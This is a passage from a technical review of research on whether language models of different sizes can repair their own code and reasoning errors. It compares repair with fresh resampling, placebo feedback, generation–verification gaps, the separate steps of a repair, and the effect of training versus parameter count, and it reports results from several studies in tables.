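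On APPS, Code Llama and GPT-3.5 mostly matched their baselines or fell behind them, with at most a marginal gain at large budgets, even though Code Llama had succeeded on HumanEval. Only 1.1% of Code Llama's repairs passed the tests on APPS, compared with 9.1% on HumanEval. For GPT-4, 10.8% passed on APPS and 49.6% on HumanEval. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seemed to benefit more from repair on the harder APPS problems, while Code Llama benefited less and fixed almost nothing at competition level (0.1%).

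This is some evidence that the models differ in ability, but not that repair is useless below a fixed size. Repair with the same 13-billion-parameter model beat resampling on one benchmark but not on the other. First-try skill doesn't neatly explain the pattern, since GPT-3.5 solved about as large a share of the introductory APPS problems as of HumanEval, yet repair beat resampling only on HumanEval.

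### Did repair harm the weaker models?

None of the tables in the study by Olausson and colleagues shows that repair made a model's programs worse. Arimbur later wrote that the study found weaker models "are harmed by self-repair" and presented the gains of newer models as an update to that finding.

The design also prevents repair from turning a solved task into a failure. A task counts as solved as soon as any program in the tree passes, so the breakage rate is zero. GPT-3.5's pass rate with repair was sometimes lower than it would have been with the same budget of fresh drafts. Repair could still have improved greatly on the first draft, which is the gain Arimbur measured, so the two studies conflict much less than the wording suggests.

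The distinction matters particularly for smaller models. A repair that succeeds 9% of the time might still be useful to someone whose system allows only one retry and requires it to be a repair, but a user who can choose between a repair and a fresh attempt needs to know how often the fresh attempt would succeed.

### Unequal temperatures and unequal stopping

Arimbur also compared the repair loop with five fresh drafts per problem on HumanEval. The table also lists how many programs each model wrote during repair, calculated from the number of problems still unsolved after each round. The fresh drafts always totaled 820 programs.

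| Model | Repair | Resampling | Programs, repair | Total tokens, repair | Total tokens, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 341 | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 236 | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 268 | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 225 | 102,000 | 223,000 |

Resampling beat repair for the 8-billion-parameter model, tied with it for Qwen3 and lost to it for the other two models. Arimbur concludes that feedback becomes more valuable than variety as models get more capable. That may well be right, but the gaps are small. The 8-billion model solved five more problems by resampling, and the 70-billion model solved four more by repair. When Arimbur ran the 70-billion model twice with the same repair prompt, its scores after two rounds differed by five problems, which is as large as these gaps.

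The temperatures also differed, with repair at 0 and resampling at 0.8, so the comparison mixes the effects of feedback and randomness. A model repairing greedily may keep making the same mistake, and a little randomness might help it find a different fix, but randomness can also spoil a program that the model would otherwise get right. Arimbur acknowledges that a fair test needs a third group, repair at a temperature above 0, but did not run one.

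Arimbur's other conclusion, that repair is always more efficient, has a bigger problem because the repair loop stopped when a program passed, whereas resampling drew all five drafts even if the first was correct. A fresh draft used about 270 to 310 tokens. If the first draft in the repair loop used the same number, each repair used about 850 to 1,000 tokens, roughly three times as many.

With the same stopping rule, resampling would probably have used fewer tokens than repair. If 80% of the 70-billion model's first drafts pass, at most 20% of the problems need any of the other four drafts. Resampling would then average at most 1.8 drafts per problem, or about 83,000 tokens in total, compared with 112,000 for repair. Using the difference for more drafts could have narrowed or removed the larger model's lead.

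With a better repair prompt, which made the model reason about the error before writing a fix, two rounds of repair took the 70-billion-parameter model to 96.3% and Qwen3 to 97.0%, well above their resampling scores. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 77.4%, still below the 79.9% it got from fresh drafts. The instructions for fresh drafts asked for code alone, so some of the larger models' advantage from repair could come from the chance to reason, which an evaluator could also allow in fresh drafts.

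### A placebo for feedback

Even with equal budgets, a feedback prompt is longer than a fresh one and also contains the failed code, an instruction to correct it and information from the tests. *Falsification, Not Exposure*, by Mehmet İşcan, separates the effects of some of these differences in three models that run easily on a laptop: Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion.

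İşcan chose tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ for which a model had already written eight programs, none of which passed the visible tests. This gave 290 model-task pairs, covering 202 different tasks. In each condition, the model wrote four more programs at a temperature of 0.8. A pair counted as solved if at least one program passed both the visible and hidden tests.

The "facts" in the table are up to six visible test cases that the failed program got wrong, with their inputs and outputs. The placebo replaces them with the same number of bulleted general statements about requirements.

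| What the model saw besides the task | Average prompt length (characters) | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 406 | 26 |
| Instruction to correct a failed solution | 478 | 23 |
| Facts only | 655 | 15 |
| Failed code and instruction | 1,290 | 8 |
| Failed code, instruction and placebo | 1,476 | 11 |
| Failed code, instruction and facts | 1,483 | 26 |

Showing the failed code without any facts gave the worst result. Resampling solved 25 pairs that this condition did not, and failed on 7 that it did solve, a net difference of 18. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this favorable to resampling would occur about once in a thousand tries. Adding the facts to the failed code also brought a net gain of 18, with 21 pairs gained and 3 lost. İşcan had seen both differences in an earlier run and found them again with new programs, though on the same tasks.

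The placebo condition tests whether the facts helped because of their content, since a longer prompt, a list of bullet points or a reminder to be careful could each change a model's output regardless of what it contained. The placebo keeps the same failed code, instruction, layout and number of bullets, and it solved only 11 pairs. Code with facts beat it by a net 15 (22 against 7), so the details of the failed tests probably account for most of the improvement. The match is close but imperfect because the two kinds of bullet differ in wording and in how many numbers they contain, and a list of inputs and outputs looks more like code than a general reminder does.

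It is less clear why the failed code hurt performance so much. İşcan later added the instruction-only condition to check whether telling the models about a failure was enough to cause the drop. The models solved 23 pairs in that condition, close to the resampling result, so the instruction is unlikely to be the cause. The remaining explanations are the code itself and the length of the prompt, and this experiment doesn't separate their effects.

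Giving the model facts about the failures without the code also did worse than resampling, by a net 11. A list of failed cases may be confusing without the program that failed them.

### What the tie at 26 means

Resampling and code with facts each solved 26 pairs, but only 6 of those were the same. A user who tried both would have solved 46 pairs, at twice the cost.

An equal score in one sample doesn't show that two methods are equally good. İşcan's 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.4 to +4.4 percentage points. That is wide given that each method solved only 9.0% of the pairs, so feedback could plausibly be much better or worse than resampling. To show equivalence, which İşcan doesn't claim, a researcher would have to decide in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, perhaps 2 points, and then collect enough data to rule out anything bigger.

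The tie also depends on the budget. After two programs, code with facts had solved 17 pairs and resampling only 8, so a study that stopped there would have found a clear win for feedback. Resampling caught up by solving 7 more pairs in the third round and 11 in the fourth. This late surge was presumably luck, since every fresh draft came from the same prompt and there is no reason to expect later drafts to be better.

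The choice of tasks also affects the comparison. İşcan kept only tasks on which eight drafts had failed, which removes the ones where resampling does best. Code with facts led by a net 10 among the 109 pairs where the failed program already passed at least a third of its visible tests, while resampling led by 8 among the 159 where the program passed none. It makes sense to discard a program unless it is nearly right, but İşcan found this split only after seeing the results.

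A follow-up on 69 of the more promising pairs gave a weaker result. Code with facts beat resampling by a net 6, which could easily be chance, and beat the placebo by just 1. In a separate sample of 60 pairs not used in the main experiment, the placebo was ahead by 2. Both samples are too small to overturn the main result, but they make it hard to be confident that test details help models of this size.

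### From a loss at 1.5 billion parameters to a tie at 7 billion

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, extended the placebo comparison to models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each Qwen2.5-Coder model wrote one greedy draft for each of the 378 MBPP+ tasks. If the draft failed, the model got up to eight further attempts at a temperature of 0.8 in every condition, which supplies the comparison missing from Arimbur's experiment. The placebo was the failed program with only a notice that it was wrong. In the last condition, the model also had to diagnose the fault in words before rewriting the program.

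| Model | First try | Resampling | Placebo | Test results | Test results and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, repair with test results scores 12.2 points higher than the first try but 6.1 points lower than resampling. At 7 billion parameters, the four methods score too close together to separate.

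All conditions stopped at the first passing program, and resampling used the fewest output tokens at every size. Diagnosis used 5.5 times as many output tokens as resampling for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 times as many for the 7-billion one, where it solved about three more tasks. Verma took the test results from the same suite used for scoring, so any advantage from seeing those tests went to repair. This makes repair's failure to win more convincing.

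Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, meaning that a model shown its failed program tends to stay close to it. When the models saw their earlier code, 33% to 68% of the retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% with resampling. Asking the models for a diagnosis reduced the copying by about a third.

A second experiment makes prompt length alone a less likely explanation. Verma put two solved programs from other tasks into the prompt, which adds a similar amount of code, and found no significant effect at any of the three sizes. The models were writing first drafts rather than retries, so this isn't quite the control that İşcan's experiment lacked, but it suggests that a model's own failed code affects it in a way that other code doesn't.

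The two studies differ on whether test details help. Verma found no significant difference between test results and the placebo at any model size, whereas test details clearly outperformed a placebo in İşcan's main sample. İşcan provided up to six failed cases at a time and used only tasks that remained unsolved after eight attempts, either of which could explain the difference. Chance could also explain it, given İşcan's own follow-ups.

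### Is the loss about size or about first drafts?

Verma repeated the test with two DeepSeek-Coder models and an uncompressed copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Across all six models, the gap between placebo and resampling shrinks as the first-try pass rate rises, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma concludes that the quality of the first draft determines the gap, regardless of the model's size or family, because anchoring to a better draft does less damage.

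Part of that correlation is built in, however. A model that fails more tasks has more tasks on which to lose points. Dividing the loss by the share of tasks that failed at first, as the repair rate does, changes the picture:

| Model | First try | Loss against resampling (points) | Loss as a share of failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, uncompressed | 56.1% | 7.9 | 18% |
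| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 56.6% | 6.1 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 | 7% |

The 1.3-billion-parameter model solves far fewer tasks at first than the 3-billion one, yet both lose about 17% of their failed tasks. The 3-billion and 6.7-billion models have almost the same first-try score, but the larger one loses less. On this measure, size fits the results at least as well as first-draft quality does. The differences are modest and two of the six results come from the same model, so they can't establish which factor fits better. They suggest a gradual change, with no sign of a size at which repair suddenly starts to work.

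Adnan and Kuhn's results on BigCodeBench extend the comparison to larger models. On tasks that ordinary repair had left unsolved, repair with one execution trace beat six fresh programs by about 3 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and by about 11 points for the 72-billion-parameter model. Traces add a lot of input, so the comparison would be less favourable to repair if it counted total tokens.

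Training can also change which method works better for a model of a given size. In *RLEF* (2024), an 8-billion-parameter model mostly did better with fresh attempts before it was trained to use execution feedback. After that training, several rounds of repair did better than the same number of fresh attempts.

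## Which step fails in smaller models

In the earlier four-step example, a model had the same chance of success at every step of a repair. Real models are probably better at some steps than others. One may overlook the error, another may find the faulty line but misunderstand why it fails, and a third may understand the fault but still write a broken fix. The final pass rate does not distinguish between these failures.

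An evaluator can test each step separately by supplying everything that comes before it. The table uses the odd-numbers program, which returned 13 instead of 12.

| Step | In the odd-numbers program | How to test it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | The result 13 is wrong | Mix correct and faulty programs and ask which are which |
| Locate it | The fault is in `for x in lst` | Reveal that the program is wrong and ask for the faulty part |
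| Explain it | The function never checks where a number stands | Point to the faulty part and ask for the cause |
| Write the fix | Loop over `lst[::2]` | Supply a correct explanation and run the new program on hidden tests |

The evidence on these steps comes from different models and tasks, and much of it concerns maths and logic puzzles instead of code.

### Noticing an error

A failed test shows that the code is wrong, so a model's ability to detect its own errors matters mainly when it has no tests or only unreliable ones. Li measured this ability by showing three models their own wrong answers to school maths problems and asking whether each was correct. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its errors, DeepSeek-Chat 57% and Claude 3 Haiku 10%. But every answer was wrong, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

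Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, avoided this problem by mixing 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions. Their task was a logic puzzle in which the solver has to work out who is a knight, who always tells the truth, and who is a knave, who always lies. The table shows the verdicts of two Gemma 3 models before and after a round of training on preferences derived from each model's own verdicts.

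| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 16 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 51% |
| 4B | 26 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 55% |
| 1B, after training | 18 of 50 | 39 of 50 | 57% |
| 4B, after training | 31 of 50 | 41 of 50 | 72% |

Before training, the 1-billion-parameter model caught more wrong solutions than the 4-billion one, but only because it rejected more solutions overall. It rejected 35 wrong solutions and 34 correct ones, about what guessing would produce. The 4-billion model rejected 29 wrong and 24 correct, which, with so few solutions, isn't clearly better than guessing either. Qi and colleagues emphasise that the larger model accepted more of the correct solutions, but it may simply have been more lenient. The difference after training is more convincing, although the test puzzles came from the training set.

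The gap is larger between the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models. With a general prompt, the smaller model judged 58% of knights-and-knaves solutions correctly and the larger one 90%. With a prompt written for these puzzles, the figures were 53% and 68%. Size seems to help a lot with noticing errors, but the larger model's apparent advantage fell from 32 points to 15 with the puzzle-specific prompt. Both comparisons used only 60 questions.

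A model may also miss an error that it is able to notice. Tsui found that models, including some leading ones, overlook errors in their own answers more than the same errors in a user's message. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 41% less often, in relative terms, when the error was in its own answer. In two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Tsui identified a pattern of internal activity that differs depending on where the error appears. Changing that activity made the models correct more of the errors in their own answers.

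### What a model's own verdict is worth

Noticing is useful only if the model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this with the generation–verification gap, which is how much accuracy improves when a model's own judgement selects or weights its answers. For a model f that writes answers and a model g that judges them, they define it as

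$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here J is average accuracy, û is the score that g gives each answer, and w turns that score into a weight. In the simplest case, w is 1 for answers that score above a cut-off and 0 for the rest, so the gap is the accuracy of the answers kept minus the accuracy of all the answers. When f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much the model can improve by judging its own answers.

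The two error rates of the judge determine the gap. If a share a of the answers to a question is right, and the model accepts right answers with probability s and wrong ones with probability e, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{as}{as+(1-a)e} - a$$

A model that accepts correct and incorrect solutions equally often has a gap of zero, however good its answers are. In the Gemma test, half of the solutions were correct. The untrained 1-billion-parameter model accepted 31 solutions, of which 16 were correct, so filtering would raise accuracy from 50% to 52%. The 4-billion-parameter model accepted 47, of which 26 were correct, so filtering would raise accuracy to 55%.

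Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which, like the repair rate, adjusts for how much room there is to improve. For each question, they divide the improvement by the share of answers that were wrong, then average the results across questions.

They sampled 128 answers to each GSM8K question and had the model judge every answer once. In one method, the model wrote a short justification and a verdict. In another, they measured the probability that the model gave to the word "Correct" and kept the highest-scoring answers. The gaps below are in percentage points.

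| Model | First-answer accuracy | Gap, written verdict | Gap, probability | Relative gap, written verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | −0.02 | −0.62 | −0.03% |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | 4.07 | 7.18 | 14.1% |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6% | 3.55 | 4.84 | 21.8% |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.21 | 4.59 | 0.4% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | 2.36 | 4.69 | 16.5% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.51 | 2.39 | 20.2% |
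| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | 0.16 | 2.33 | 0.3% |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4% | 3.98 | 5.14 | 13.8% |

Song and colleagues write that the two 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models and Llama-2 7B have a zero or negative gap under nearly all ways of judging, and conclude that small models can't improve themselves. Their detailed results support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, where six of eight gaps are negative. For each of the other two models, seven of the eight gaps are positive.

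The positive gaps are less than one point when the model has to write out its judgement. When the judgement is taken from the model's probabilities instead, Qwen-2 0.5B has a gap of 4.59 points, larger than the gap for the 72-billion-parameter model in the same family. A very small model can apparently contain some information about which answers are right that doesn't appear in its written critiques. That information is fragile, since a stricter fixed cut-off turned the same model's gap into a loss of 6.59 points.

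For some kinds of written judgement, Song and colleagues found that the relative gap grows roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. One exception is the Qwen-1.5 family, where the relative gap for written verdicts rises to 14.1% at 7 billion parameters, drops to 7.8% at 14 billion and then rises again. The ordinary gap shows no clear trend, because stronger models have less room to improve.

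These were all base models, which haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants. The trend disappeared in the assistant versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen2.5, and most people who debug with a language model use an assistant version.

The task matters too. Song and colleagues gave the models 288 small sudoku puzzles, which are easy to check by row, column and quadrant. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's score from 8.8% to about 26% but didn't help the 7-billion-parameter model. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama-3 70B got slightly worse. Song and colleagues suspect that training data contains many checked maths solutions but few checked sudokus. On trivia questions, where checking an answer requires the same knowledge as giving it, no model gained much.

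### Finding the faulty line

There is less evidence on how this step depends on size. Python's error messages sometimes identify the fault for the model, and Arimbur's results suggest that this helps. When a program uses an undefined name, the message contains that name and usually the line number. The seven models together repaired about 77% of HumanEval programs with such errors and about 66% of those with syntax errors. They repaired only about 45% of programs that ran but returned the wrong output, which was the most common failure for every model.

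The difference probably also depends on how hard the fault is to fix once it is found. Fixing an undefined name may only require adding an import, while fixing a wrong output may require a new method. On MBPP, where programs are shorter and a fault could be in fewer places, the models repaired about 63% of wrong outputs. The percentages also combine all seven models, so they don't show whether smaller models have particular trouble with wrong outputs.

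Giving a model the location of its error would be a more direct test. Li tried a similar test in maths, but the location was the model's own guess. GPT-3.5 corrected 26 of its 168 errors with this hint and 45 without it, and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 19 of 148 with it and 43 without it. Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected 8 of 30 with them and 5 without them. A wrong guess may be worse than no guess because it directs the model to the wrong step. To measure how much a correct location helps, an evaluator needs to know where the error is, which is easiest with planted bugs.

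Without a trace, a model has to work out the values one step at a time to find the line where one goes wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this skill in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without writing out any reasoning. They tested Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion.

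Apart from the two 4-billion models, all of them got the first turn right almost every time. The larger models then kept the total correct for many more turns, although even Qwen3 32B had made a mistake in more than half of the runs by turn 15. Small differences in reliability matter a lot here. If every step succeeds independently with probability p, the number of steps after which half of the runs contain an error is

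$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If errors are independent, a model that traces each step with 99% accuracy has about a 50% chance of tracing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance over 693 steps. A larger model may therefore be able to follow a much longer program even if it is only slightly more accurate on each line.

### Explaining the cause

The best-known evidence about the explanation step comes from *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson et al.), which split the repair between two models. One model read the failed program and the error message and explained the fault, and the other used that explanation to write a new program.

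On HumanEval, Code Llama, with 13 billion parameters, used explanations from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. On the harder APPS problems, Code Llama used explanations from GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 used explanations from GPT-4. In every pairing and at every budget, the model solved more tasks with the other model's explanations than with its own or with fresh drafts. On HumanEval, Code Llama did better with GPT-4's explanations than with GPT-3.5's.

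So the 13-billion model could write repairs that it could not work out alone. This is especially clear on APPS, where repair with its own explanations had mostly matched or lost to fresh drafts. (The budget counts programs, so it leaves out the extra cost of running the stronger model.)

GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, had the same weakness. Olausson and colleagues took 40 failing programs that GPT-4 had written and recruited 16 people to explain the faults. For each program, two people each wrote a note and GPT-4 wrote two. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from every note, and the table shows how many passed.

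| APPS difficulty | With GPT-4's notes | With people's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Each column covers 2,000 repairs but only 40 programs, so the results for separate difficulty levels are rough. Olausson and colleagues also judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 notes plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 written by people. Seven of the notes written by people expressed some uncertainty, while none of GPT-4's did.

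They conclude that poor explanations of what is wrong with the code hold models back. That is a reasonable reading, but a note can contain more than an explanation. For the odd-numbers program, "the fault is in the loop" gives only the location, and "the function never checks where a number stands" gives the cause. A note that recommends looping over every second element gives the fix. A model that succeeds with that last note may have needed help finding the fault, explaining it or fixing it.

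Only 2 of the people's 80 notes contained blocks of code or pseudocode, so GPT-4 wasn't simply copying a finished program. But people suggested a specific small change in 42 notes and a large one in 23, such as treating the task as a different kind of problem. GPT-4 suggested small changes even more often, in 54 notes, so the number of suggestions alone doesn't explain why people did better. People's suggestions were also more often correct, and a correct suggestion supplies much of the repair even without code.

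The experiments therefore show that diagnosis is a major bottleneck, if diagnosis includes choosing the fix, but they can't show that explanation alone is one. A researcher could test this by writing three notes for each program, the first giving only the bug's location, the second adding the cause and the third adding the fix, and seeing which addition helps most. The experiments also don't show how the bottleneck depends on model size, because OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

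Arimbur's comparison of prompts provides more evidence on model size. The shortest prompt contained the error message and a request for a corrected function. The second called for a short explanation of the bug before the fix, and the third for step-by-step reasoning about what the error showed, what caused it and how to fix it. The table gives the repair gain after two rounds on HumanEval, with the number of failing programs repaired in brackets.

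| Model | Error message only | Explain, then fix | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8 (16 of 56) | 10.4 (17 of 56) | 11.6 (19 of 56) |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.7 (6 of 20) | 6.1 (10 of 19) | 7.3 (12 of 17) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 (11 of 31) | 11.0 (18 of 28) | 12.2 (20 of 26) |

Step-by-step reasoning raised the 8-billion model's gain by 1.8 points over the shortest prompt, and the 70-billion model's by 5.5 points. With only the error message, all three models repaired about a third of their failures. With step-by-step reasoning, the 8-billion model still repaired only 34%, while Qwen3 repaired 71% and the 70-billion model 77%.

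This fits the idea that smaller models write explanations that are too poor to help them. The exact numbers are uncertain, though, because each prompt was tested in a separate run and the first drafts differed between runs. In the main experiment, the 70-billion-parameter model repaired 46% of its failures in two rounds with the shortest prompt. Using that figure would make the improvement smaller but still large. The step-by-step prompt also covers locating the fault and planning the fix, so it doesn't isolate the effect of explanation any better than the borrowed notes do.

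### Writing a fix that breaks nothing else

Code Llama's success with explanations from another model suggests that a 13-billion-parameter model can often write the fix once it is told what to change. But even with notes written by people, 47% of GPT-4's repairs failed overall, and 85% failed on competition problems. Some of those notes were wrong or incomplete, so the step of writing the fix doesn't account for all the failures.

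Fixes can also replace one fault with another. Arimbur describes a HumanEval problem on which Llama 4 Maverick went from a wrong output to an undefined name, then back to wrong outputs, and finally to a program that didn't finish in time. On another problem, Llama 4 Scout went through a type error, a wrong output and another type error before it passed. If only the last result is scored, the first sequence gets the same score as five identical failures. Comparing the tests that passed before and after each repair would show whether the model had broken something that worked.

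When a model revises without test results, it can also ruin answers that were already correct. Qi and colleagues measured this on 100 knights-and-knaves puzzles. In one round of criticism and revision, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model corrected 27 of its 41 wrong answers and spoiled 12 of its 59 correct ones, for a net gain of 15. They give no counts for the 1-billion-parameter model, but report that it spoiled about as many answers as it corrected, especially on harder puzzles. The smaller model may fail first at noticing errors, since a model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones will revise both.

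They then trained each model on its own revisions, using cases where it had judged its first answer wrong and a later one right. The table compares the improvement from this training with the improvement from training that used verdicts based on the correct answers. The last column is the first improvement divided by the second.

| Model | Before training | Trained on own revisions | Trained with correct verdicts | Share of the improvement |
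|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |

Within the Gemma family, larger models clearly made better use of their own feedback. Qi and colleagues suggest that models with at least 12 billion parameters are better suited to this kind of training, although 12 billion was the largest size they trained this way. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model doesn't fit a simple size threshold. It gained far less from its revisions than the 4-billion Gemma model, perhaps because it could solve fewer of the puzzles to begin with.

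This experiment measures how well a model answers after training, not how well it repairs a particular answer.

### Why weaker models can correct more of their own errors

In Li's maths experiment, DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of the three models, corrected the smallest share of its errors. If larger models are better at most of these steps, we would expect the opposite. Li calls this result the accuracy–correction paradox and attributes it to the deeper errors that stronger models still make.

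Each model attempted the same 500 GSM8K problems, which Li had chosen for their length and number of steps. DeepSeek made 30 errors and corrected five of them. If its true correction rate matched the other two models' combined rate of 28%, it would correct five or fewer of 30 errors about 12% of the time, so the reported difference in correction rates could easily be due to chance.

A less prominent result is stronger evidence. When the models had up to three rounds to check and solve each problem again, GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors, Claude 61% and DeepSeek only 20%. That gap is far too wide to be chance, but it may have little to do with recognising errors. Claude noticed only 10% of its errors when asked about them directly, yet corrected 29% in a single round. It probably solved many of the problems correctly by starting again from the beginning. A weaker model fails more problems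 that it is capable of solving, so another try helps it more. Li did not compare correction with fresh attempts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from trying again.

Song and colleagues provide a way to reconcile the paradox with the benefits of size. They had Llama-2 and Qwen-2 models judge one another's maths answers. Stronger judges produced a larger generation–verification gap on the same model's answers, but for a given judge the gap shrank as the model that wrote the answers got stronger, because its errors were harder to detect.

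A larger model therefore tends to be better at judging errors, but its own errors tend to be harder to judge. The share of them that it corrects can go up or down, depending on which effect is larger, so Li's result is weak evidence that smaller models are better at correction. The result also isn't directly about size, because "weaker" here means less accurate, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed its model's size.

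### Errors that stay in the context

In a repair loop, the model usually rereads its earlier mistakes before it tries again. Sinha and colleagues found that this can cause further mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. Using the running-total task again, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, which shows that the length of the history was not the only problem.

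Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, so size solved most of the problem of length. But their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to reach the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the history. Another possible reason is that each turn's reasoning is removed from the history, so the model works on the next turn without it.

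Asking a model to check its earlier answers helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks used up the available context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The thinking Qwen models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks. Removing old turns worked better, but this is possible only when the task doesn't depend on them.

Keeping a running total is very different from debugging. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could still keep a counter that goes up by 1 each turn where they failed to keep a running total, so the amount of work in each turn matters. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed records of failed runs from three AI agent benchmarks and subjectively estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning.

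Their main experiment also didn't mark the earlier answers as wrong, whereas a repair prompt identifies the program as faulty. That label may protect a model somewhat, but failed code still harmed models below 2 billion parameters in the comparison with fresh attempts. Arimbur's loop limits exposure to failed code by showing the model only its latest failed program, which is a sensible precaution at any size.

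## Size or training?

StarChat-beta, with 16 billion parameters, gained nothing from Reflexion on HumanEval. Llama 3.1 8B, with half as many parameters, gained 9.8 percentage points on the same benchmark in Arimbur's repair loop. Size can't explain why the smaller model gained more. Feedback probably explains part of the difference, since Arimbur supplied correct tests and StarChat-beta had to write its own, but the two models were also trained very differently.

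Most comparisons between a small model and a large one have this problem to some degree. Models from different families or years differ in the text they were trained on and in instruction tuning, which is training on requests paired with good answers. They also differ in reinforcement learning, where people or software score the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Even Arimbur's two Llama 3 models differ in more than size, because the 8-billion-parameter one comes from release 3.1 and the 70-billion one from release 3.3. Some of the gap in their repair rates may come from changes Meta made between the releases.

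Changes between releases of a model can matter a lot. *RLEF* tested two releases of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, with up to three attempts per problem. Llama 3.0 8B solved 3.2% of the test problems and Llama 3.1 8B solved 10.5%, while Llama 3.1 70B solved 27.5%. An evaluator who compared Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.0 8B might attribute the whole 24-point gap to size, but the gap shrinks to 17 points when both models come from the 3.1 release.

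### One family, one recipe, several sizes

A clean test of size needs models that differ only in the number of parameters, with the same data and the same stages of training. All the models also need the same kind of feedback when they debug. Two sizes are enough to show whether self-debugging improves or worsens with size, but showing the shape of the trend takes more sizes, ideally with several training runs at each.

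Even then, "the same training" can mean the same text, which gives larger models more compute, or the same compute, which means larger models are trained on less text. Self-correction grows during pre-training at a fixed model size, so this choice can change the result. It may not matter to a user choosing between released models, but a researcher who wants to know how much parameter count contributes has to pick one.

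To measure the effect of training, a researcher changes the training and keeps the size fixed. *RLEF* varied both size and training by putting Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters through the same kind of reinforcement learning, although the smaller model got more training updates. The models trained on about 12,700 CodeContests problems. After each failed attempt, they received the results of the visible tests and tried again, up to three attempts in total. The reward was 1 if the final program passed all tests, including hidden ones, and −1 if it failed any. A response without valid code received a penalty of 0.2.

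The table gives the percentage of problems solved with three attempts, either as fresh drafts or as one draft and up to two repairs.

| Model | CodeContests, fresh | CodeContests, repair | HumanEval+, fresh | HumanEval+, repair | MBPP+, fresh | MBPP+, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before | 11.8 | 10.5 | 65.3 | 63.9 | 58.3 | 60.5 |
| 8B, after | 9.7 | 16.0 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 57.0 | 63.1 |
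| 70B, before | 26.2 | 27.4 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 66.9 | 70.2 |
| 70B, after | 30.3 | 40.1 | 78.6 | 80.4 | 67.6 | 72.2 |

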